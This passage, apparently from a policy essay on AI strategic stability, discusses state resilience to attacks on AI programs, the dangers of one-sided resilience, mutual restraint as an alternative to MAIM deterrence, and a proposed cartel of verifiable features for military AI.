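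A government with a long timeline needs another reason to pay for this protection. Jackson (2026) gives one in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, which treats resilience and risk management as core parts of competing in AI. That argument should appeal to A, even if B's reason for building the same defenses would be fear of losing six months.

Resilience can cause problems if only one side has it. Suppose A can recover from any attack in three months and B would need six. A could then strike B knowing that an equivalent response would delay A only half as long. People had a similar worry about missile defenses during the Cold War, because a state that could block retaliation might be more willing to attack. Each side therefore has a reason to encourage resilience in its rival, or at least not to threaten the measures that make the rival's program harder to disrupt.

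*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, instead of relying on MAIM's threats to attack. Restraint depends more on beliefs about AI than resilience does, because a government has to think its rival will hold back too. Timelines matter again as soon as the two sides have to decide what restraint is worth, as the payment A wanted for a six-month pause shows.

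Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognize through a "cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require features such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. These features could stop a state from mistaking an ordinary commercial data center for a military one. They would do less to reassure a government that feared an intelligence recursion, because it might also want to stop a civilian system that designed its own successors. An attacker could also use the features to choose its targets.
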